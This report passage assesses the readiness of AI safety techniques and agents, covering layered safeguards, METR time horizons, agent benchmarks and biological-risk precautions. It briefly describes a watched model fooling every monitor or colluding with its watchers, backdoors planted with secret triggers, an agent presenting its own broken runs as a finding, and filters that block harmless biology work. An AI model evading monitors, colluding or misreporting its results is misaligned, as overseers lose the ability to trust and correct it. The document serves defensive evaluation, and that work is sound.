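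Autoencoders could keep a higher rating as a tool for exploration. Smith and colleagues still find them useful for examining a dataset or a strange failure when nobody knows what to look for, and a person can check the results. The researchers chose a test that the method should have passed. When it failed, they put fundamental work on the method aside and moved people to other work, but said they might return to it if its main faults were fixed. This is close to what GAO wants from an off-ramp.

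### Behaviour that is rare or has not happened yet

Some safety techniques guard against things that almost never happen, such as a serious attempt to make a biological weapon. Others guard against what developers fear future models may do, such as conceal their aims from testers. Level 9 requires a failure rate measured in real use, but there may be no real cases from which to measure one for these techniques.

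Suppose a monitor faces 20 genuine attempts in a year and stops them all. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be about 15 per cent. A year with no attempts would provide no information about whether the monitor could stop one. The developers would still learn how often it breaks down and how many harmless requests it blocks, and it could deserve a readiness level of 9 on those measures. Similarly, a reactor's emergency cooling pump can start at every drill without ever facing the accident it is there for. Assessors should rate running well and stopping the harm separately, because a buyer who sees only one number will probably assume it covers both.

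Developers can also test a technique by deliberately training a model to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger, then checking whether the technique detects or removes the behaviour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to remove such behaviour. A failure like that is good reason to lower a technique's readiness rating, but a success is weaker evidence for raising it, because the behaviour may take a different form in a model that acquired it by accident.

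Planted tests could bring a technique to level 6, and running well in a released product could then bring it to level 7. By definition, a technique cannot reach level 9 for behaviour that no model has yet shown, and waiting does not help much if each new model is more capable than the last. Dung and Mai list sudden jumps in capability among the conditions that could defeat many techniques at once, because a method may work only up to some level of ability. They suggest keeping alternative methods in reserve for such a case, as the Navy kept backup technologies for its patrol aircraft.

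### Layers that fail together

Companies usually combine several safeguards, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. In an example from Dung and Mai, ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they all failed in exactly the same cases, the system would still fail 10 per cent of the time, as often as with one safeguard.

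Real safeguards are somewhere in between. Take two layers, each of which misses a fraction *p* of attacks, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The fraction that gets past both is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each layer misses 10 per cent, *p* is 0.1 and the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Attacks that get past both | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
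|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a slight correlation between the two layers' failures nearly doubles the number of attacks that get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, a layer that catches 90 per cent of all attacks catches fewer than half of those that get past the other layer. A developer who tests each layer separately would not detect the correlation.

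Layers that work in different ways should be less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues scored about 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers and found that a probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. They had trained the probe and the classifiers on similar data, so the difference probably arises because the probe reads activations instead of text.

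A second stage does not always add a second layer of protection, however. In Anthropic's cascade, the classifier examines only the traffic that the probe flags, so it cannot catch an attack that the probe scores as harmless. If the probe missed 2 per cent of attacks and the classifier missed 10 per cent of the rest, the cascade would miss 2 + 9.8, or 11.8 per cent, of all attacks. The cascade mainly saves money, and it protects well only if the probe is set to flag almost anything suspicious.

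The layers' failures may also be more correlated under new attacks than under the old ones used to measure them, because an attacker who faces two layers will search for whatever beats both. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, raises a similar problem for systems in which some models watch another. It recommends that developers first show that unrelated failures are unlikely to coincide, and then go through the ways in which failures could be linked. For example, the watched model might find one trick that fools every watcher, or the watchers might cooperate with it. An ordinary software bug, like the one in Anthropic's first trial, could also disable several classifiers at once.

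Dung and Mai examined whether seven techniques for making models behave well might fail under each of seven conditions. Working by reasoning rather than experiment, they tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, though with notable differences. A less reliable second layer can therefore protect better than a more reliable one if its failures are independent of the first layer's. If the first layer misses 10 per cent, adding a layer that independently misses 20 per cent lets 2 per cent through, while adding one that misses 10 per cent with a correlation of 0.5 lets 5.5 per cent through.

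Several half-ready techniques can together make a ready system, but assessors cannot work out the system's level from the levels of the techniques. The minimum rule does not apply, because it is for parts that a system cannot do without, and a second layer is there so that the system still works when the first fails. Assessors have to test the layers together. They can collect attacks that get past one layer and run them against the other, then pay skilled people to look for attacks that get past both. Two techniques at level 5 could reach level 6 as a pair if they passed that test.

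## Judging whether an AI agent is ready for real work

Suppose a software company is considering using an agent to fix the bugs its customers report. In the vendor's demonstration, the agent reads a report, finds the fault in the code and repairs it. This is good evidence that the agent has fixed one bug, weak evidence that it fixes bugs reliably, and almost no evidence that developers can leave bugs to it. In conversation, people tend to shorten all three claims to "the agent can fix bugs".

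| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has done the task | A recorded success that somebody else can reproduce | 3 or 4 |
| The agent does the task reliably in tests | Repeated trials on many realistic examples, with a measured failure rate | 5 or 6 |
| An organisation can depend on the agent | Real work under the organisation's own rules, with a count of what went wrong | 7 to 9 |

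Dependence covers three levels because it comes by degrees, from a pilot on real bugs at level 7 to months of ordinary use with a known failure rate at level 9. (A single success counts for much more when the worry is that an agent could do harm.)

### What a time horizon measures

METR publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the 50 per cent *time horizon*, the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. One eight-hour task, described in a review on the blog emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip.

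METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take, then runs each agent six times on every task. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50 per cent. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

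In November 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting a 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours. Long tasks were also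 scarce in the set METR introduced in January 2026. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. The November update added longer tasks.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

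A company also has to convert METR's hours into the time its own staff would need. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so a 27-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer 27 hours. A developer who knows the project might finish it much sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that software can check, unlike the work in most jobs.

### From half the time to nearly always

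An agent that fails half the time has passed a test of ability, but few companies could depend on it without checking everything it does. They need to know how much shorter a task must be before the agent nearly always succeeds. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in 2025, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Ord's hypothesis is that an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay at every moment. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

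chance of success = 2^(−*t* ÷ *h*)

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability *p* is

*t* = *h* × log₂(1 ÷ *p*)

For a horizon of 27 hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

METR also estimates horizons at 80 per cent, which makes part of the hypothesis testable. In the next table, the figures for the two older models, both made by OpenAI, come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, which quotes METR. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates from February 2026.

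| Model | METR's 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's hypothesis | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

All three models had shorter 80 per cent horizons than a constant failure rate would predict. The gap is largest for Opus 4.6 but also least certain, because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March and a later summary puts the model's 50 per cent horizon at about 12 hours. If a model with a 27-hour horizon fell short by similar proportions, its 80 per cent horizon would be between 2 and 6 hours instead of 8.7. The 99 per cent horizon of 23 minutes in the first table may also be too long. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

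A likely reason for the shortfall is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's formula assumes that every attempt at tasks of a given length has the same chance of success, but on about two-thirds of these tasks the outcome never varied.

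For a company with one narrow job, an agent may be dependable even at a task length where the average success rate is about 50%, provided the job belongs to the third of tasks that GPT-5 always completed. Running the agent again won't help if the job belongs to the third that it always failed. The horizon doesn't show which group a job is in, so the company has to test the agent on that job.

The rate of improvement matters too. Under Ord's hypothesis, an agent needs a horizon 69 times the length of a task to complete it 99 per cent of the time. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow 69-fold in about 22 months. If the trend continued and the hypothesis held, by autumn 2028 models would nearly always complete tasks they now complete half the time.

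### From the benchmark to the job

Agents have a longer record in coding than in any other kind of work, and it shows how a good test score can fail to carry over to real work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. Companies quoted their scores for years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

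The tests also accepted poor changes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers, the people in charge of a project's code, rejected half of the changes that had passed. They objected that the code was poorly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Automatic tests mostly check whether a program works now, but maintainers also have to work with the code later.

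The maintainers' verdict is more useful to the company with the bugs, because its own developers will have to decide whether to merge each fix into the product. But a judgement that somebody would merge a change is still a test result, and level 7 requires people to merge real changes and find out what happens.

A whole day of work is a broader test than a single fix. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* describes a trial of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, in which duties changed and the agent had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, but 13 of the models completed fewer than 20 per cent. Ord's formula gives 79 per cent for a nine-hour task and a 27-hour horizon, so the best result is roughly as expected, although a day of changing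 duties isn't quite the same as one nine-hour task. The gap between Fable 5.2 and most of the other models is more striking. At best, two or three of the models could do a day's work, and even those often failed.

Epoch AI tested the models on its own staff's work. The first round, in October 2026, used 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a checklist of what they would expect from a colleague. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the checklist items on average.

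In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call a score of 65 per cent "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, but it set their text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like that could meet many items on a checklist and still mislead anyone who acted on it.

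The second round, less than a month later, tested six models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a buyer who relied on the index would have missed the difference. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so they may have been ready for that job, which Epoch already gives to outsiders.

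METR's newer tests also find that agents are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

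Some critics think the benchmarks are very misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80 per cent success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The multiples are probably too large. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of ability, and they reach 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success for September 2026. METR's own highest figure in November was about the same, but at only 50 per cent success. Even if the true 80 per cent horizon on METR's tasks was 2 hours, the low end of the range above, it would still be ten times as long as 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed. The rest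 presumably comes from the messiness of real work. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

### Useful before they are reliable

Work that falls short of an employee's standard can still help somebody who is prepared to correct it, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. A newer model also helped people more than an older one in a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly gave participants one of the two models and asked them to make a training script run faster, with eight hours of active human time each. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times on one task with a measurable result. Everyone in the pilot had a model, so it does not show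 how much faster either group was than people working without one.

Whether an agent that often fails is worth using depends mostly on how cheaply somebody can check its work. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, checking the agent's result takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the task from the start, the average time is

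*c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

which is less than *T* whenever *c* is less than *p* × *T*. An agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks saves effort if a check takes under four hours. Many programming tasks easily meet this condition. A research article may not, since finding a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's could mean repeating much of the analysis.

The company then depends on both the agent and the reviewer, so it should rate them together, as it would two layers of safeguards. It needs to test how many faults the agent makes and how many the reviewer catches, especially if the agent doubles the number of changes and the reviewer gives each one half as much attention.

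Sometimes an agent passes the threshold and the company can drop most of the checking. Epoch removed a simple charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. It has evidence from readiness levels 7 to 9 for this one task, but the same model fails at designing a more complicated graphic.

### What surrounds the agent

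An agent can do its task correctly and still do damage. Sure's example is an IT agent that resolves an incident quickly but exposes sensitive diagnostic data. Several readiness scales for agents therefore rate the controls around the agent as well as its ability. Four of these controls matter most to the company with the bugs.

*Permissions* limit what the agent can do, whatever it decides. Sure warns against treating the agent's access as the same as its user's, because a senior developer may be allowed to change the live billing system while the agent that helps her doesn't need that access. The bug-fixing agent could read the code, edit a separate copy and run tests there, without access to customers' data or the live service. Any approval must come before a consequential step takes effect, as with the finance agent's $75,000 payment, because a log only helps investigators afterwards.

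*Monitoring* has to catch failures that the agent doesn't report. Somebody should check a random sample of its accepted fixes as well as the ones that cause complaints. The records need enough detail to show what the agent read, which tools it used and who approved the result. Sure suggests replaying a recorded action after changing one condition, such as withdrawing the approval, to see whether the system now refuses it. The company can use this to test the control directly before anything goes wrong.

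*Ownership* means that a named person is responsible for the agent and can switch it off. Bousetouane adds that the organisation should decide in advance how it will handle incidents and when it will reassess the agent. Without an owner, the team that installed the agent and the software vendor may each assume that the other is watching for problems.

*Rollback* is the ability to undo what the agent did. Code is fairly easy to roll back because developers keep every earlier version and can restore one within minutes, although they should practise doing so. But nobody can recall an email that has reached a customer or make leaked data secret again. An agent whose mistakes are reversible can reasonably start work at a lower success rate than one whose mistakes are permanent.

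### Rewriting a vague claim

The vendor's brochure might state that "our AI agent can handle software maintenance". An assessor cannot test this, because it doesn't specify which maintenance, under what conditions, how often the agent succeeds or who checks the result. The company could replace it with the following claim:

> Version 3 of the agent, with its current instructions and tools, fixes bugs that customers report in our two billing services when the fix would take a developer who knows the code four hours or less. It works from the written report alone. The developer in charge of each service accepts at least 80 per cent of its fixes without changes, and we later undo fewer than 1 in 200 of those we accept. A developer reviews every fix, and the agent cannot release anything itself.

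The company could test the acceptance rate by giving the agent 100 old bugs from its private records, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. Someone other than the vendor should choose the bugs, and the reviewers should not know which repairs came from the agent. If they accept 87 or more, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above 80 per cent. If they accept only 80, the true rate could easily be 75 per cent. A good result would put the claim at level 6, and a pilot on new bugs could then raise it to level 7.

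The limit of 1 in 200 is much harder to establish. By the rule of three, the company needs about 600 accepted repairs with none undone. If customers report ten suitable bugs a week and the developers accept eight of the repairs, that takes 75 weeks, and the vendor will probably have replaced version 3 long before then. A limit of 1 in 50 needs only 150 such repairs, or about 19 weeks. The company might reasonably accept this weaker limit, since a developer reviews every repair and can restore the old code in minutes. The same evidence would not justify letting the agent release repairs by itself.

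## Why a dangerous capability needs a different standard of proof

The software company can wait for its 150 clean repairs because its own developers fix the bugs in the meantime. A buyer who waits for proof loses some time but avoids a bad purchase. If a regulator required the same proof that an AI model can help somebody build a biological weapon, it would have to wait for the harm that the rules were supposed to prevent. The claim would reach level 9, proven in operation, only once somebody had built the weapon and used it.

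A low rating should not reassure the regulator much either, since it may only mean that nobody has tried hard to draw the ability out.

### Two rules for two kinds of mistake

Suppose that relying on a safeguard brings a benefit *B* if it works and a loss *L* if it fails, and that *p* is the chance that it works. Relying on it is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which rearranges to

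*p* > *L* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

If the benefit *B* is 1 and the loss *L* is 99, the safeguard must be more than 99 per cent likely to work. The required probability is much lower when failure loses little. For an agent whose eight-hour task takes an hour to check, *B* is 7 and *L* is 1, so the agent must be more than 12.5 per cent likely to succeed.

For a dangerous capability, let *q* be the chance that the model has it, *c* the cost of a precaution, and *H* the harm that the precaution averts if the capability is real. People pay *c* either way, so the precaution is worthwhile when *q* × *H* > *c*, or

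*q* > *c* ÷ *H*

If the precaution costs 1 and averts 100, a chance above 1 per cent is enough.

These two rules apply the same standard. A company that skips the precaution is relying on its model being harmless. It saves 1 if the model is harmless and loses a net 99 if it isn't, so by the first rule it should be more than 99 per cent sure that the model is harmless. In both cases, whoever claims safety bears the heavy burden of proof.

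Neither rule uses a readiness level as an input. Someone still has to judge from the file of evidence how likely the claim is to be true, because level 5 does not mean a 50 per cent chance that it is.

### A trial with 153 novices

By 2025 leading AI models were outperforming experts on written tests of biology, including questions about laboratory procedures and how to fix experiments that go wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps a beginner at a real laboratory bench. (This is a different Hong from the one at Epoch AI.)

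The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

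Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). No single task showed a significant difference either. Growing cells came closest, with 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeding and 55.3 per cent of the internet group. But the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

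Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overstate how much models help novices, because experts write the questions. Unlike experts, novices may not ask precise questions or notice wrong answers. For example, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one model.

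How far should this result reassure anyone? The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Suppose an official had put the chance of such a doubling at 10 per cent beforehand. The trial would miss a real doubling 64 per cent of the time, and would correctly find nothing about 95 per cent of the time if AI made no difference. After a result that is not significant, the official's estimate should be

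(0.10 × 0.64) ÷ (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

or 7 per cent. The AI group actually did slightly worse on the core tasks, which lowers the estimate further, to perhaps 4 or 5 per cent. That is a real change, but it is still well above a bar of 1 per cent.

### Precaution before demonstration

One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, the first that Anthropic released with its classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic called switching them on "a precautionary decision". Nobody had shown that the model could help people with a basic scientific education build such a weapon, but its test scores had risen so far that the company could no longer confidently rule it out.

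By the second rule, the precaution was probably the right decision, although the trial, which began a month after that release, might seem to show that it was a false alarm. The company did not have the trial's results in May 2025, and the precaution's expected drawbacks were small. Classifiers of that kind had increased refusals of real requests by less than half a percentage point and computing costs by about a quarter.

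The null result now supports a fairly narrow claim, that models from mid-2025 did not greatly help novices with four hours' training in AI to finish difficult laboratory work within eight weeks. The evidence was already six months old when it was published, and GAO's experts would not trust a readiness rating for longer than that. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had a time horizon of about an hour and a half on METR's tasks, compared with 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026. Those tasks are mostly software, so they are only a rough guide to biology. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

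Researchers also disagree about whether hands-on skill is much of a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give too much weight to *tacit knowledge*, the kind people learn by doing. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half the novices learned to grow cells without any AI, although experts had expected this to be hard. Far fewer than expected managed the later tasks.

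Anthropic now uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model reaches CB-1 but not CB-2. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on difficult scenarios with the model's help. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 27 of the 32 participants thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but doubts that such exercises would give advance warning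 of a sudden jump in ability. He also wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has another threshold, for AI that greatly speeds up the development of AI. The faster models improve, the less time anyone has to find and fix their faults. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can meet this threshold. Either a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. The second test covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so it can apply before the doubling happens.

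On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. On 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it distinguished from what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the research is heading, not about a single model.

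A readiness scale alone could not have triggered this gate. Each level records what somebody has already demonstrated, and researchers can demonstrate a doubled pace only after training and testing several models at that pace. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators" and that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

Safeguards also take time to build. Suppose a company's measurements run three months behind and its safeguards take six months to build. If it waits for a measured result before starting work on safeguards, the models will have had nine months to improve by the time the safeguards are ready. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(9 ÷ 3.6), or about 5.7, in nine months. Safeguards designed only for the measured 27-hour horizon would then be used on models with a horizon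 of about 150 hours.

GAO calls it unacceptable for a buyer to assume that an immature technology will mature on schedule. For a dangerous capability, it is more prudent to lean toward assuming that it will. A series of dated ratings still helps, because it shows how quickly the capability has been advancing and provides a starting point for forecasts.

Outsiders cannot rerun a forecast as they could a test. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Others thought the company was late. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR,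 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that this had happened by mid-July.

Zinner reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely, and a pace of 1.97 can hardly be much safer than 2. The second rule avoids this false precision because it requires only a reasonable chance that the danger is real or will be by the time the safeguards are ready. But an early warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and in November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

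### What a low bar can justify

A critic might reply that a bar of 1 per cent justifies restricting almost anything. It is hard to be 99 per cent sure that a capable model cannot help with some terrible project, and *c* ÷ *H* shrinks towards zero as people imagine larger disasters.

Part of the answer is that the rule applies separately to each extra precaution. The figures in this table are invented and assume that a dangerous capability, if real, would do 100 units of harm. Each row includes the measures in the rows above it.

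| Precaution | Total cost | Harm averted | Chance needed to justify the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records and investigate suspicious use | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Block clearly dangerous requests | 1 | 80 | 1.5% |
| Limit the whole subject to vetted users | 5 | 95 | 27% |
| Withhold the model from everyone | 30 | 100 | Never |

Blocking dangerous requests costs an extra 0.9 and averts a further 60, so it is justified if the chance of danger is at least 1.5 per cent. Withholding the model costs another 25 and averts only another 5, so it would not be justified even if the danger were certain. A 2 per cent chance of danger therefore supports the first two steps but neither of the others.

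This answer depends on the estimate of harm, which is speculative. If the disaster were a hundred times as bad, the probability needed to justify each measure would be a hundred times lower, and withholding the model would make sense at a 5 per cent chance. The harm that a biological safeguard averts depends on how many people would try to make a weapon, how much AI would improve their chances, and how many people the weapon would kill. The novice trial estimates only the second of these. An official can at least repeat the calculation with a range of estimates. Cheap measures such as keeping records will probably be justified across most of the range. If an expensive measure is justified only at the highest estimates, the official should say that the decision relies on them.

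The harm done by precaution is also uncertain, and people who worry about disasters may underestimate it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, points out that making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from snake venom. A filter that slows such work could delay new vaccines and drugs as well as annoy users.

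False alarms also reduce trust. At launch, Anthropic stopped Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. According to Constantin, some users' sessions stopped halfway through harmless tasks, and the filter became a running joke. Many false alarms are almost unavoidable when the danger is rare. Suppose that 10 in a million biology questions come from somebody trying to make a weapon, and that a filter catches all 10 but also blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It will block about 10,000 harmless questions, which make up 99.9 per cent of all the questions it blocks. Biologists may then move to a model with weaker safeguards, which adds to the filter's drawbacks and reduces the harm it prevents.

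A precaution can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted eleven months. A small chance of danger is enough reason to install a filter. But if a company relies on the filter to justify releasing a stronger model, then by the first rule it needs strong evidence that the filter works and is switched on.

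### Precautions in steps, and how to lift them

Anthropic already varies the strictness of its biological precautions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In August 2026 Anthropic also narrowed the original filter on Fable 5, which cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, but it still restricted virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company conceded that these restrictions left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development and promised access for trusted researchers.

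Grading can go wrong if a company misjudges who is dangerous. WDBO reports that Anthropic aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices, because it thought those models were too weak to help sophisticated users with dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the biological cases involved the more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. These cases are a reason to keep records even where heavier precautions seem unnecessary, although they do not show that the older models gave anyone much help.

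When a company imposes a precaution, it should also state what evidence would lead it to lift the precaution. Otherwise the precaution may last until user complaints force its removal. For the novice threat, the evidence could be a larger trial with current models. By a standard approximation, a trial with about 550 people in each group would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. If that trial found no significant difference, the official whose estimate began at 10 per cent should lower it to about 0.6 per cent, below the 1 per cent bar. The company could then remove the restrictions aimed at novices and keep the ones aimed at experts.

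A trial of 1,100 people would be slow and expensive, and newer models would be on sale before it ended. In 2025, intermediate steps showed AI's effect more clearly than completion did, so counting them should give a usable answer with fewer people. The company could also set a date, perhaps six months ahead, by which it must either publish new evidence for the restriction or relax it.

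## How regulators and AI companies judge readiness today

When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, it gathered the evidence, weighed it and made the decision itself. This is normal in AI, where the companies that build the most advanced models mostly write their own rules for releasing them, and governments have only begun to add theirs. These rules are a kind of gate, like Milestone B for a weapons programme, so it is fair to ask who does the rating, what evidence they see, and whether a low rating changes anything.

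### The companies' own gates

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company released its Astra model, looks most like a readiness gate. It sets two thresholds in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the *High* threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the *Critical* threshold could create an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

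OpenAI staff choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and what score it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Senior management can accept or reject the group's recommendation. Outsiders test the safeguards only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available.

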